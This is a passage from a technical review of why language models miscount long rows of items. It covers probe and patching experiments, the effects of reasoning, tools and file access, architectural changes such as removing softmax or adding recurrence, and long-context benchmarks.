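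So the count that a probe reads at the last position is a by-product, even when the model answers correctly. This is further evidence that a perpendicular count direction is not the cause of wrong answers. The model writes its answer in the later layers along different directions, those of the number tokens in the unembedding. Dai and Fan found that the same directions carry the answer when a model copies a number from the prompt or looks one up in a list, so models use them to output numbers in general.

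In the later layers, a probe could also often read the last digit of the count separately, as if the model stored it on a dial with ten positions. But turning this dial by one to nine steps changed the answer in at most 6 of 180 prompts per model, and never to the number the turn implied.

### Moving a count from one row to another

The models do use the count at an earlier stage, while it is still spread over the row. Dai and Fan shifted the count by up to eight in either direction at every item from a chosen point onward. When they did this around the middle layers, the answer shifted in the same direction in three of the six models. Each unit of shift moved the answer by 0.52 in Gemma 4 26B, 0.43 in GPT-OSS 20B and 0.20 in GPT-OSS 120B, so a shift of eight moved Gemma's answer by about four. Random changes of the same size had little or no such effect at most of these sites.

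Earlier shifts had no effect, presumably because later layers recomputed the count from the row. Shifts made after the answer had formed came too late to change it. Shifts at the layers tested hardly affected the other three models. These models may use the count at a layer that Dai and Fan did not test, or store it in another form.

The effect vanished in rows beyond a model's capacity, where each unit of shift moved the answer by at most 0.1. These results would be hard to explain if the model still had a good count and only failed to use it in the answer, unless it had begun to store the count differently. In Gemma, random changes to the state now moved the answer strongly, even though shifting the count had little effect.

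A last experiment shows which part of the row holds the running count. Suppose one row has 30 letters and another has 20. Dai and Fan copied the states of the final letters in the second row over those in the first, left the text unchanged, and added new letters to the first row. If they add five, a model that continues from the copied states will answer 25, while one that counts the text again will answer 35.

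When Dai and Fan copied the states of the last eight items, GPT-OSS 20B gave exactly the total those states implied in 10 of 13 test cases and was within one of it in 12. Copying one, two or four items was not enough. Gemma 4 26B needed twelve items and was exact in 9 of 20 cases, and GPT-OSS 120B was exact in 7 of 18. Writing a row's own states back into it changed nothing. When the copied items came from the middle of a row, the models continued from the count at that point.

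The copied states also had to enter the network early to transfer the count. In networks with 24 to 36 layers, copying them at about layer 10 or later had no effect on it. This resembles what Hasani and colleagues found on short lists, except that the larger models seem to rebuild the running count from a group of recent items rather than from the last one alone.

The same operation had some effect on a task that involves no counting. Gemma 4 26B read where several objects were and how two swaps moved them, then had to say where each object ended up. Dai and Fan replaced the states for the second swap with states from a history in which the first swap had been different. The model gave the location from the other history in 28 to 59% of cases, depending on the version of the task, compared with 13 to 39% after an edit that changed nothing. The effect was small in some versions, but it suggests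 that the recent states hold a summary of what has happened so far, of which a running count is one example.

### When a model knows the count

To show that a model contains the right count but doesn't report it, researchers need to find an exact count in its internal states on the prompts it gets wrong, and evidence that this count reflects the items and not just the length of the prompt. Dai and Fan separated count from length by using rows that mixed a target letter with other letters. The directions for count and length were nearly perpendicular inside the models, so the count was more than a measure of length. But the count was only approximate. A probe came within one of the right total in 43 to 86% of cases and matched it exactly in only 19 to 29%. The probe was exactly right more often than the model's own answer in three of the six models, and less often in the other three.

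By this standard, the description fits small totals best. Garcia's probe recovered counts of up to nine animals, in passages of varying length, far more accurately than the model reported them. The lists of Ait Hou and colleagues are also a strong case, although length could have helped reveal the count. For such totals, the remedy is to change how the network turns the count into an answer. No single late block has proved to be the obstacle in every model, and the most successful repair changed attention throughout the network.

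The description does not fit the evidence for rows longer than a model's capacity. The probes found no exact count there, and shifting the count no longer changed the answer. The early layers still hold a rough estimate of the row's length, and a better route to the output could deliver only that estimate. The estimate would also explain some of the round guesses in the counting catalogue.

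## What written reasoning and tools change

A model in reasoning mode can write down one item at a time and use its notes, instead of having to produce a total in a single pass through its layers. How much this helps depends on the items. In two large comparisons from 2026, reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points on records scattered through a long text, but it left the median counting capacity unchanged on rows of identical letters.

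### Records scattered through a text

Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, hid 1 to 20 records in essays and asked models how many there were. Each record was a sentence giving a different city's audit score. The passages were 1,000 to 20,000 tokens long. They compared answering immediately with reasoning first in 12 groups of open-weight models with roughly 4 to 32 billion parameters, using 30 passages for each combination of length and count.

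Immediate answering worked only for small totals. Even in the shortest passages, the median accuracy across the groups was 100% with three records, 30% with ten and 0% with twenty. Reasoning improved the average in every group:

| Model | Immediate answering | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 31.8% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 47.7% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 54.8% | 98.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 28.4% | 59.8% |
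| Ministral 3 8B | 50.1% | 78.1% |

Shan and colleagues looked inside Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B while the models processed passages of about 10,000 tokens. When the models answered immediately, some attention heads at the last position attended to all the records at once, which the paper calls broad retrieval. Switching off 32 of Qwen's 1,152 heads changed its answer by an average of 55% of the true count, while switching off random heads from the same layers changed it by 4%.

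Broad retrieval gives an imprecise total. Random variation in the final state, relative to the distance between neighbouring totals, was about eight times as large for totals of 8 to 10 as for totals of 1 to 3. This was mainly because the average states for neighbouring totals were closer together at higher totals. The same compression appears in the calculations for a single attention head, where each extra item changes the average less than the one before.

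With reasoning on, the models listed the records one by one. Just before the model wrote each new entry, certain attention heads attended mainly to the next record in the passage, a pattern the paper calls targeted retrieval. In one example from Qwen, a head gave the correct record about 90% of the attention it gave to all the records.

The list also made the running count easier to read from the model's states. Shan and colleagues averaged Qwen's states for each count from 1 to 10, then matched new states to the nearest average. This gave the right count 98% of the time for entries in the written list and 46% of the time for records in the passage. The comparison favours the list because the researchers used only correct traces with numbered entries, where the count was often already in the text.

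### Which notes the model uses

Interventions show that the models depend on the list. When Shan and colleagues switched off the targeted heads, Qwen failed to write the correct next entry 60 percentage points more often, and Gemma 80 points more often. Switching off random heads raised these failures by 10 and 7 points, respectively. The effect on the final count was less specific to the targeted heads. Switching them off raised the failure rate for the final count by 100 points in both models, but switching off random heads also raised it by 37 points in Qwen and 57 in Gemma.

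The researchers then erased the states of either the original records or the written list before the model gave its total. Accuracy stayed at 97% in Qwen and 70% in Gemma without the records, but fell to 1% and 15% without the list. By that stage the model was counting its own list and no longer relied on the passage.

In another experiment, using lists without numbers, Shan and colleagues copied the state of a later entry, say the sixth, over that of the fifth. The model then usually skipped a record and wrote the seventh city next, in 24 of 30 trials with Qwen and 21 of 30 with Gemma, and nearly always continued correctly from there. The model therefore uses the copied state to find its place in the passage, but that state contains both a running count and the name of a city. The model could be relying on the city alone, which would not be possible in a row of identical letters.

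### How errors add up over a list

Listing items turns one hard estimate into many easy steps, but every step has to succeed. If each fails independently with probability γ, the chance of a correct total for N items is

(1 − γ)^N

| Items | γ = 1% | γ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 0.74 |

A model that finds the next record 99% of the time would therefore look reliable at twenty records but get most totals wrong at a hundred. Shan and colleagues estimated γ separately for each passage length and added a constant rate of other failures. For counts left out of the fit, the formula's predictions of median accuracy were typically off by 3.6 percentage points. The estimated γ rose with passage length, so each step was slightly more likely to fail in a longer text.

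The formula assumes that errors are independent and never cancel. Because γ is estimated from final answers, it does not directly measure failed retrieval. The formula also predicts poorly outside the lengths used to fit it. When fitted to passages of up to 20,000 tokens, the best version was typically off by 44 points for Qwen3 32B on passages of 25,000 to 100,000 tokens.

Some of those failures were not caused by missed records. On passages of 100,000 tokens with a single record, Qwen3 32B was right in 22 of 30 trials when it answered immediately but in only 14 when it reasoned first. Twelve reasoning traces hit the 4,096-token limit, nine of them while repeating phrases. The model was also working far beyond its original context of 32,768 tokens without the usual adjustment for longer texts.

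Older results on letters show that the chance of an error at each step can rise even in short inputs. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini with one token per letter, and its written running counts were nearly always right on 10 to 20 letters. If its error rate had stayed at about 0.2% per letter, it would have been right about 93% of the time on 30 to 40 letters. Its actual accuracy was 56%, which corresponds to an error rate of about 1.7% per letter.

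### Reasoning about identical letters

Dai and Fan measured 90 models with reasoning on and off. They were left with 77 comparisons after excluding eight models whose providers ignored the request to turn reasoning off and five that wrote no reasoning in either setting. The median change in capacity was zero, although reasoning used 224 times as many tokens. The middle half of the changes ranged from a loss of 3 items to a gain of 7. Capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two.

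With reasoning on, the scan ended for sixteen of these models because they ran out of tokens, not because they gave wrong totals. Dai and Fan retested them with a limit of 32,768 tokens instead of 8,192. The table shows some of the results, marked "at least" where the scan ended before wrong answers set a boundary.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on, 8,192 tokens | Reasoning on, 32,768 tokens |
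|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | at least 70 | at least 80 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 76 | at least 56 | 93 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 83 | at least 41 | at least 40 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 35 | at least 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 320 | at least 264 | at least 331 |

Using the larger limit would raise the median change only from zero to one item. Thirteen of the sixteen models ended between 40 and 121 with reasoning on, although they had started anywhere from 10 to 139. Many of these figures are lower bounds, but they fit Dai and Fan's view that reasoning replaces the silent count with another method that has its own limit. The switch helps models that count poorly in silence but can hurt those that already count well.

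They attribute the lack of a general gain to the fact that a written note helps only if the model can match it to a place in the input. After listing Seoul, a model can find the record that follows Seoul. But after writing "150" partway through a row of a's, it can't find the next letter this way, because all the letters are the same.

To test this, Dai and Fan gave three models long tasks in which every step had a distinct word or line. In one task, the models followed a shuffled chain of words, each pointing to the next. In another, they applied the rules of a four-state machine to a series of input words. Claude Sonnet 5, with a CC of 89, followed chains of up to 299 links. GPT-5.6 Terra, with a CC of 115, carried out 320 steps of the machine with 97% accuracy.

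These models can therefore carry out long sequences of steps. The third model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, fits this pattern less well. It could count up to 352 identical letters, but could apply a list of only up to 276 additions and subtractions to a starting number.

Switching reasoning on and off in the same models gives a cleaner test. Thirteen models tracked four objects through a series of swaps, each described separately in the text. With reasoning, 12 of the 13 could follow more swaps, and the median increase across all 13 was a factor of 4.6. Reasoning increased their CC by a factor of only 1.07.

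Models can sometimes make a useful list even when tokens repeat. Shan and colleagues trained two small transformers to count three target letters in shuffled passages of 256 characters, with totals of up to ten. The model that listed each occurrence before answering reached 95% accuracy, compared with 21% for the one that answered immediately. Other characters separated the repeated letters, so each occurrence had different surroundings. The comparison used only one training run for each method.

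### Numbering or grouping the letters

If a model miscounts because it loses its place in the row, it could avoid this by copying the row with a number after each letter and reporting the last number. Confusing one letter with another would not matter, since they are all alike. The model would only need to stop after the right number of letters.

Models can stop at a given point when that point is set in advance. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, identify a general mechanism in Llama 3.1 70B that tracks how many tokens remain before a target, for example when the model writes a sentence of exactly twelve words. When a model numbers a row of repeated tokens to count them, however, the stopping point is the unknown total.

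Claude Sonnet 5 can copy much longer rows than it can count. If it could number the items as reliably as it copies them, it could count rows as long as those it can copy. Numbering may disrupt the copying, because a numbered list no longer matches the original text. Models may also seldom number every item from start to finish.

Dai and Fan examined 697 reasoning traces that ended in a wrong count, using a language model to help sort them by a fixed set of rules:

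| What went wrong | Traces |
|---|---|
| Repeated checks used up the token budget | 140 |
| Numbering stopped at a round total | 125 |
| Numbering ran past the end of the row | 96 |
| The last group had the wrong size | 95 |
| The model settled on an answer before counting | 57 |
| The model used a correct formula with a guessed number | 56 |
| The total never reached the final reply | 55 |
| The model described a method without carrying it out | 47 |
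| The model counted an inaccurate copy of the row | 26 |

The two numbering failures are what one would expect from a model that can't detect when to stop. In one trace, the model numbered items up to 1,000 before writing that it had not yet counted the actual row. In others, it stopped at a round number, which helps explain why round numbers are so common among the wrong answers.

Splitting the row into groups runs into the same problem at the end. A row of 297 letters makes 29 groups of ten and one of seven. The model can keep writing correct groups of ten, but the number of groups and the size of the last one both depend on where the row ends. In 95 traces, only the last group was wrong. In another 56, the model calculated the number of items as one more than the number of commas, but it guessed the number of commas.

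In 434 of the 697 traces, the final answer did not follow from the written reasoning. This could happen even when the answer was correct. One model with a CC of 132 abandoned its tally at 93, then correctly answered 198. Such a model seems to be reporting a count it did not write out, which would explain why reasoning so often leaves CC unchanged. However, some providers show only a summary of the reasoning, so part of the counting may be hidden.

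Models that lost count did not recover by writing more. They used 9 to 230 tokens per letter, although writing out the row once takes only three or four per letter. Beyond the CC, the median trace used about 2,100 reasoning tokens when the answer was correct, about 2,700 when it was wrong, and about 6,400 when the model gave no number. Harder rows could cause both the longer traces and the errors, so these figures do not show that long reasoning itself causes errors.

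### Dividing the input beforehand

Grouping works better when the input already contains the groups. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) divide a large counting task into independent parts small enough for the model to count reliably. The model counts each part and adds up the results. The paper reports high accuracy on counts that were otherwise too large for the models.

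The study also traced this process inside the network. The count for each part forms in the model's internal state at that part's last item. Particular attention heads carry it to an intermediate step in the model's answer, and the model adds the partial counts at the end. Each internal count stays within the range where the model is accurate, and the written steps only record the results.

Dividing a sequence into numbered parts lets a model tie a note to "part 12" even if every item in that part looks the same. But errors still accumulate across parts. If a model counts each of 30 parts correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get all 30 right only about 74% of the time.

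The method also depends on where the divisions come from. Some texts are already divided into paragraphs or table rows, but a plain row of letters has no divisions, and a model has to copy the row correctly to add them. A program could add them, but it could also count the letters directly.

### Traces that copy the prompt

When models reason about a long text, their reasoning can turn into copying it. In *Copy Less, Ground More*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models arithmetic problems in texts of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, with the relevant numbers scattered among many irrelevant ones. They measured what share of the three-token sequences in each reasoning trace also appeared in the prompt. Between the shortest and longest texts, this share rose from 20% to 30% in Claude Opus 4.5 and from 42% to 71% in Qwen3.5 Plus.

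Reasoning traces that copied heavily from the prompt were more often wrong. DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy on 64,000-token texts was 55 to 64% when less than 40% of the ten-token stretches in the trace were copied from the prompt. At higher levels of copying, accuracy fell to 11% and then to zero, while the traces grew from about 21,000 tokens to more than 58,000. The same pattern held among problems with equal numbers of steps, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it. Copying could still be a result of the model losing track, not the cause of its errors. Correct traces also copied from the prompt, but more of what they copied was relevant.

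In the most extreme example, a Qwen3.5 model had to find the three most frequent words in a long list of made-up words. It copied the list until it had used its entire 16,384-token budget, and never answered. Its trace overlapped the prompt by 97.6%. The text was in the 32,000-token range, so a full copy would not have fit within that budget.

Fang and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5 models with a reward for correct answers, a small bonus for copying relevant passages and a larger penalty for copying irrelevant ones. On texts of up to 128,000 tokens, the 9-billion-parameter model averaged 74.8, compared with 70.2 after ordinary reward training. With the bonus but not the penalty, it averaged 61.9, because the bonus encouraged it to copy everything.

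On the word list, ordinary training stopped the copying, but the model then repeated the most frequent word until it ran out of tokens. The model trained with the new reward found all three words in 2,920 tokens. It estimated the frequencies instead of counting them, which is enough to rank words but not to give an exact total. When every item in a text matters, a model has no irrelevant passages to leave out.

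### Programs that read the text directly

Code solves the counting problem if the program has the right input. For a row of a's in a file, a single command is enough:

```
grep -o "a" row.txt | wc -l
```

When a model counts by running a program, it only has to write the command and report the number, so it doesn't need to represent the total until the program has found it. If the code is never run, the model has to produce the total itself, as when Gemma 2 wrote a Python program and made up the output.

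If the row is only in the model's context, the model has to copy all of it into the program, so the copying limit applies. For example, if Gemini 3.7 Flash leaves out a block of 100 letters when copying a row of 500, the program will return 400, the exact count of what it received. This wrong total looks more trustworthy than a guess. Giving the tool a file name instead avoids the problem, in line with Dai and Fan's advice to pass a reference.

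Storing the text in a file also helps with retrieval. In *You don't need long context* (2026), Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues compared models given a whole text in context with models that could search files and read up to 8,000 characters at a time. The table shows results on three collections of tests. RULER includes finding facts and frequent words. In Counting-Stars, models must report 32 marked numbers scattered through a text. BABILong consists of short reasoning problems hidden in books.

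| Test | Opus 4.5, whole text | Opus 4.5, files | GPT-5.6 Sol, whole text | GPT-5.6 Sol, files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, share of answers found | 62.5% | 95.7% | 65.5% | 96.4% |
| Counting-Stars, all correct | 65.1% | 81.2% | 76.6% | 81.2% |
| BABILong | 67.1% | 92.0% | 70.7% | 94.0% |

The RULER texts were 256,000 and 500,000 tokens long, and Claude Opus 4.5 has a context limit of 200,000, so its low score without files is to be expected. GPT-5.6 Sol can take in over a million tokens, yet it gained almost as much from files. Neither result isolates the effect of a shorter context, because the models with files also had search commands that scan a text exactly.

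### Summarizing the context

Agents can also fill their context with their own work. Belcak and colleagues limited this with compaction. When a conversation reached a set length, in some cases as low as 8,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary and continued in a new conversation containing only the task and the summary. On six sets of long tasks, including repairing software and searching Wikipedia, accuracy changed by between −3.7 and +5.6 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and between −3.3 and +4.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

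Other models performed less well. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, the open-weight Qwen3 Coder Next's score on a software repair test fell from 53.0% to 3.6%, mostly because the model's long replies left little room to make progress between summaries.

A summary can preserve a running total but not every item counted. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent that tosses a coin many times. A short note can record how many heads have come up so far, but no summary of fixed length can keep the result of every toss, so the agent will eventually be unable to report a particular one, such as the 412th. They propose saving the full history outside the context and letting the agent search it. A program could then find the 412th toss or recount the heads without the model having to copy the record.

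## Which limits go away when the architecture or the training changes

To find out which limits belong to a particular design, researchers change one part of a small model and retrain it, or prove what a design could do. An architecture can express a rule if some setting of its weights computes the rule, and it can learn the rule if training can find such a setting from examples. Whether a given model learns the rule depends on its own training run.

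### Removing the normalization

Attention loses the total because it averages, so a model that sums instead should keep it. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* tested this with one-layer transformers that read grids of colored cells. In each cell, the model had to output how many cells in the grid had that cell's color. The training grids were no larger than 6 × 6.

The researchers removed the softmax and layer normalization, then restored the normalization one block at a time. The table shows accuracy in percent.

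| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 | 12 × 12 | 20 × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.5 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 27.4 | 30.8 |
| No softmax or normalization | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No softmax, normalization in attention block | 99.97 | 98.5 | 80.9 | 46.0 | 33.8 |
| No softmax, normalization in MLP block | 97.5 | 75.5 | 40.5 | 28.0 | 34.1 |

The model with neither step was still perfect on 100 × 100 grids. Each cell gave a weight of about 0.23 to every cell of its own color and almost none to the others, so each match added the same amount to the sum. Under a softmax, the weights on the matching cells would add up to 1 no matter how many there were.

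Normalization causes a different problem, because it ties the output to the range of values seen in training. The researchers confirmed this on a simpler task. They trained a network to reproduce input numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, then tested it on numbers between −1 and 1. The mean squared error was 0.11 with normalization and 0.00008 without it.

The evidence about the softmax is weaker. The researchers never removed it alone, and the three modified models also replaced the usual MLP block with a single linear layer. The paper concludes that standard transformers cannot learn to count in a way that generalizes, but its standard model had one layer and no start token to serve as a fixed reference. Removing normalization also makes the training of deep networks less stable.

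### Comparing tokens or keeping an inventory

A start token can make up for much of what the softmax removes. In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2025) trained one-layer models to report, for each token in a sequence, how many times it appears there. For example, the correct output for A B D D B B is 1 3 2 2 3 3. The actual sequences had ten tokens each, drawn from a vocabulary of 32.

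The models counted in two ways. In relation-based counting, attention compares each token with the others and produces a single number that varies with the count. One MLP neuron can carry that number, because the output layer only has to give the right total the highest score. In inventory-based counting, attention mixes the whole row, and the MLP block uses one neuron for each kind of token, 32 in total here, to pick out that kind's share. Each share corresponds to one count because every row had ten tokens.

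Models that used attention scores without a softmax could do relation-based counting. Models with a softmax and no start token could not, because any signal common to all tokens came out equally strong whatever the count. These models came close to perfect accuracy only with at least 32 neurons and 32 entries per vector, enough for an inventory. Adding a start token made relation-based counting possible again, and one such model reached 99.9% accuracy with two neurons. Its attention weight on the start token varied with the number of matches, much as the weight on the marked token does in CountAttend.

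The softmax also has the advantage that it can reduce the weights on non-matching tokens to almost zero, so the vectors for different tokens can overlap without making the count wrong. For a model with one neuron, Behrens and colleagues' construction needs about 30 entries per vector without a softmax, but about eight with a softmax and a start token. CountAttend also needs fewer entries than there are kinds of token.

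These models had no causal mask or positional encoding. Two-layer versions behaved similarly, but with the same amount of training, accuracy fell on rows of 30 tokens.

### Counting past the training range

*Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (Chang and Bisk, 2024) tested whether models trained on rows of 50 tokens could count to 100. The models had to output a running count at every token.

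A model trained on at most 50 a's could fail to count a 51st simply because it has never produced the number 51. Training on the plain list of numbers up to 100 left accuracy beyond 50 at zero. Chang and Bisk therefore began each row with a number to count from, so the correct output for "40 a a a" was 40, 41, 42, 43. The models then saw every number up to 100 in training, but never more than 50 a's. Random shifts in the position numbers also exposed them to later positions.

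In a second task, the models gave only the last digit of the running count (the count modulo 10). In a third, they kept separate counts for ten kinds of token in a mixed row. No kind occurred more than ten times, so only the length of the row was new.

The table gives the percent accuracy of four-layer models on inputs longer than those in training. The LSTM (long short-term memory) and the simple recurrent network are older designs, while S4, Mamba and RWKV-v6 are newer recurrent models that can process a training text in parallel.

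| Model | Running count | Count modulo 10 | Separate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no positional encoding | 46.1 | 11.8 | 100 |
| Transformer, sine waves | 48.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Transformer, learned positions | 51.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Transformer, rotary | 98.9 | 11.8 | 52.5 |
| Simple recurrent network | 100 | 100 | 85.3 |
| LSTM | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| S4 | 100 | 100 | 72.9 |
| Mamba | 97.5 | 16.6 | 97.0 |
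| RWKV-v6 | 93.8 | 12.8 | 100 |

None of these transformers succeeded at all three tasks. The rotary model failed at counting modulo 10 even on the training lengths. Theory predicts this failure, because without a start token, every token in a row of identical tokens has the same state. Adding a start token raised the model's accuracy to 100% on the training lengths but only to 42% on longer rows. With the start token, the model could express the counting rule, but it didn't learn a version that extended to longer rows.

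The rotary model succeeded at the running count, but its accuracy fell to 22% when Chang and Bisk trained it on rows of 50 and tested it on rows of up to 200.

The scores are the best of five training runs, each measured at its best point in training, so they show what a design can learn under favorable conditions. The median run of the model with learned positions scored 27% on the running count, and Mamba's scored 52%. The LSTM's median was still 100% on every task. Chang and Bisk also tuned the settings of the recurrent models but used standard settings for the transformers.

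### What transformers can express

Formal work gives transformers more credit than these experiments do. In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, each row ends in a marker that occurs exactly once. If a row has n other tokens, x of them a's, the share of a's is x/(n + 1) and the marker's share is 1/(n + 1). Subtracting 300 times the marker's share from the share of a's gives

(x − 300)/(n + 1)

which is zero only when there are exactly 300 a's. A transformer without positional encoding can therefore check for any particular total, however long the row is. The check requires more precision as n grows, because one extra "a" changes the result by only 1/(n + 1).

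The proof extends this to products of counts. The network holds a number at every position, sets it to zero wherever the token is not an "a", and averages over the row. This multiplies the number by the share of a's. Repeating the step with other tokens builds any polynomial, using about one layer per multiplication.

Parity (whether the number of a's is even) is an exception. The paper proves that transformers without positional encoding cannot express it, even with the end marker, if attention splits its weight equally among the top-scoring tokens. With positional encoding, other researchers have found weights that compute parity, but these weights are hard to find through training.

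Comparisons between counts are much easier to learn. Small transformers trained to judge whether the number of b's was at most the number of a's raised to a power from 1 to 5 were at least 99% accurate on strings of up to 500 letters and 94 to 97% accurate on strings of 501 to 1,000. A model can miscount slightly and still answer correctly unless the two quantities being compared are close, so these results do not imply that the models could report either count exactly.

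### How long the training rows must be

If a model has learned a rule perfectly on short rows, it may still fail on long ones. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, calculated a training length that is enough to prevent this in idealized transformers. Suppose two one-layer models agree to within ε on every row of up to N tokens. They then agree to within a constant multiple of ε on rows of any length, provided N is on the order of the larger of

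2^(p/γ) and W² Δ⁷ m⁶ τ² / ε²

Here p is the number of bits of precision, γ is the smallest gap between attention scores, and W measures the size of the weights. Δ is the number of positions after which the positional encoding repeats, m is the number of kinds of token, and τ is how far back attention can depend on exact distance. Doubling m multiplies the second term by 64.

The proof replaces any long row with a short one in which the tokens the model attends to appear in nearly the same proportions. The model must give nearly the same output for both, so its behavior on short rows determines its behavior on long ones.

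This works well for rules about proportions but poorly for exact totals. In the start-token example, going from 300 copies to 301 changes the weight by 0.000011. With ε that small, the factor 1/ε² alone is about eight billion. A readout that magnifies the difference doesn't help, because it makes W larger. But the formula only gives a sufficient length, so a much shorter one might work in practice. It also assumes the model is right on all short rows, which training may not achieve.

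Repetition also affects copying. Izzo and colleagues cite earlier work in which transformers could copy strings longer than those in training, but only when no token repeated.

### Keeping a tally in a recurrent state

A recurrent network can count by adding one to its state after every token, so it doesn't have to recover the count from an average. In *What they do when in doubt* (2020), LSTM-based models learned to count perfectly from a single training example. In Chang and Bisk's tests, a one-layer LSTM succeeded at every task.

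The newer recurrent models were less reliable, and Chang and Bisk suspect the cause is the change that allows parallel training. The older networks apply a nonlinear function to the state at each step, while the newer ones only multiply it and add to it.

Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer that several recent language models use, shows how a simple multiplication can interfere with a tally. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, use a version that stores a matrix S and updates it at every token:

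S(t) = α S(t − 1)(I − 2β k kᵀ) + v kᵀ

The key k has length 1, v is the value, I is the identity matrix, and α and β are numbers between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the token. In a run of identical tokens, all four stay the same in the first layer. If s is what the matrix returns when multiplied by k, the update becomes

s(t) = λ s(t − 1) + v, with λ = α(1 − 2β)

When λ is very close to 1, s grows by almost exactly v with every token, so it counts the repeated tokens. With λ = 0.99, s levels off at 100v, and the 301st token adds only 0.05v. When λ is close to −1, s alternates between v and roughly zero, which shows whether the number of repeated tokens is odd or even. Most versions of the layer use β in place of 2β, so λ cannot be negative and they cannot track odd and even counts this way.

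Numerical precision still limits counting. In bf16, a tally that goes up by one at a time gets stuck at 256, because 257 rounds back to 256. A model can avoid this by storing its state at higher precision or by splitting the count over several entries.

### What a fixed-size state gives up

A tally needs very little memory. Ten bits can hold any count up to 1,023, and each extra bit roughly doubles that limit. Exact recall needs far more. Storing one of 32 possible values for each of n names takes 5n bits, so a state of fixed size eventually runs out of room as n grows. As *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) sets out, a transformer avoids this by keeping the keys and values of every token, so its memory grows with the text. At 32,000 tokens, Merrill and colleagues put this memory at 128 mebibytes for one common type of attention layer, compared with about 1 mebibyte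 for their Gated DeltaNet layer.

Brösamle compared small softmax transformers and Gated DeltaNet models by giving them a list of token pairs, then the first token of each pair in shuffled order. The softmax transformers could recall a large number of pairs, but Gated DeltaNet failed once there were too many. *HydraHead* (2026) attributes weaknesses in long-range retrieval and exact copying to the fixed size of the state.

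Brösamle's design removes attention dilution by giving each query the value of the latest token whose key matches it exactly, so other tokens cannot take any of the weight. Scalable-Softmax is a milder remedy. Language models of up to 834 million parameters with exact-match attention recalled information over longer distances than Gated DeltaNet models of similar size, but not as well as softmax transformers. They also predicted text only about as well as softmax models half their size. Exact-match attention has a further disadvantage for counting, because a head that returns a single value provides no proportion from which to work out a total.

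### Combining attention with recurrence

Hybrid models combine attention layers, which can look up exact items, with recurrent layers, which track a changing state. Merrill and colleagues prove that hybrids can express some tasks related to running code that neither kind of layer can express alone. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) studies the same combination in models that write out intermediate steps. Its proofs of what other designs cannot do don't require a conjecture that Merrill and colleagues assume.

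Merrill and colleagues tested a hybrid at scale by training a 7-billion-parameter model closely matched to Olmo 3, an open transformer. Three quarters of Olmo 3's layers attend only to recent tokens. The hybrid replaces those layers with Gated DeltaNet and keeps attention in the rest. The table shows scores on the RULER tests.

| Model | Adaptation to long texts | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
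|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | adjusted rotary encoding | 95.8 | 83.2 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid | adjusted rotary encoding | 92.8 | 90.0 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid | rotary encoding removed | 92.2 | 88.4 | 85.0 |

The paper's headline gain of 14.1 points at 64,000 tokens combines two changes. With the same adaptation, the hybrid scores 6.0 points higher, and removing the rotary encoding adds another 8.1. The two models differed in some training details, so the architecture may not account for all 6.0 points. The hybrid is slightly worse on short texts.

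In a hybrid model, extra memory may help more in the recurrent state than in attention. *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) compared a fourfold larger recurrent state with a doubled attention store. The larger state gave better predictions and better average needle-in-a-haystack scores. The doubled attention store did slightly better on recall, but the difference was no larger than the variation between training runs. It also used more memory than the larger state beyond about 4,600 tokens.

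None of these comparisons tests counting a row of identical items. Dai and Fan suggest recurrence as one route to a larger counting capacity, and Merrill and colleagues list Qwen3.5 among the hybrids with Gated DeltaNet layers, which are recurrent. But in Dai and Fan's counting catalogue, the figure for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 is only 35, below the median of 50. One model cannot show what recurrence does in general, but recurrent layers evidently do not guarantee a large counting capacity.

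Training may explain part of the gap. *Delayed Attention Training Improves Length Generalization in Transformer–RNN Hybrids* (2025) combined LSTMs, which could track arithmetic state on inputs longer than those in training, with attention, which was good at selective recall. With ordinary training, the hybrids failed on longer inputs because attention let them learn shortcuts that worked only at the training lengths. Training the attention part later prevented this, and the hybrids then worked reliably on longer inputs. The method has not yet been tried on large language models.

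## What long-context tests do and do not measure

GPT-5.6 Sol can usually find the right passage in a conversation of several hundred thousand tokens, but it loses count of a row of letters at around 100 letters, or about 200 tokens. Both can be true because finding a passage depends on only one part of the text, while counting depends on every letter. Most of the tests that developers report measure whether a model can find a passage.

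### One passage, similar passages and missing passages

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, a model must retrieve a fact hidden in a long text. The question usually shares words with the sentence containing the fact, so attention can easily match the two. According to the *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026), most current models score above 98%, which makes the test too easy to distinguish between them.

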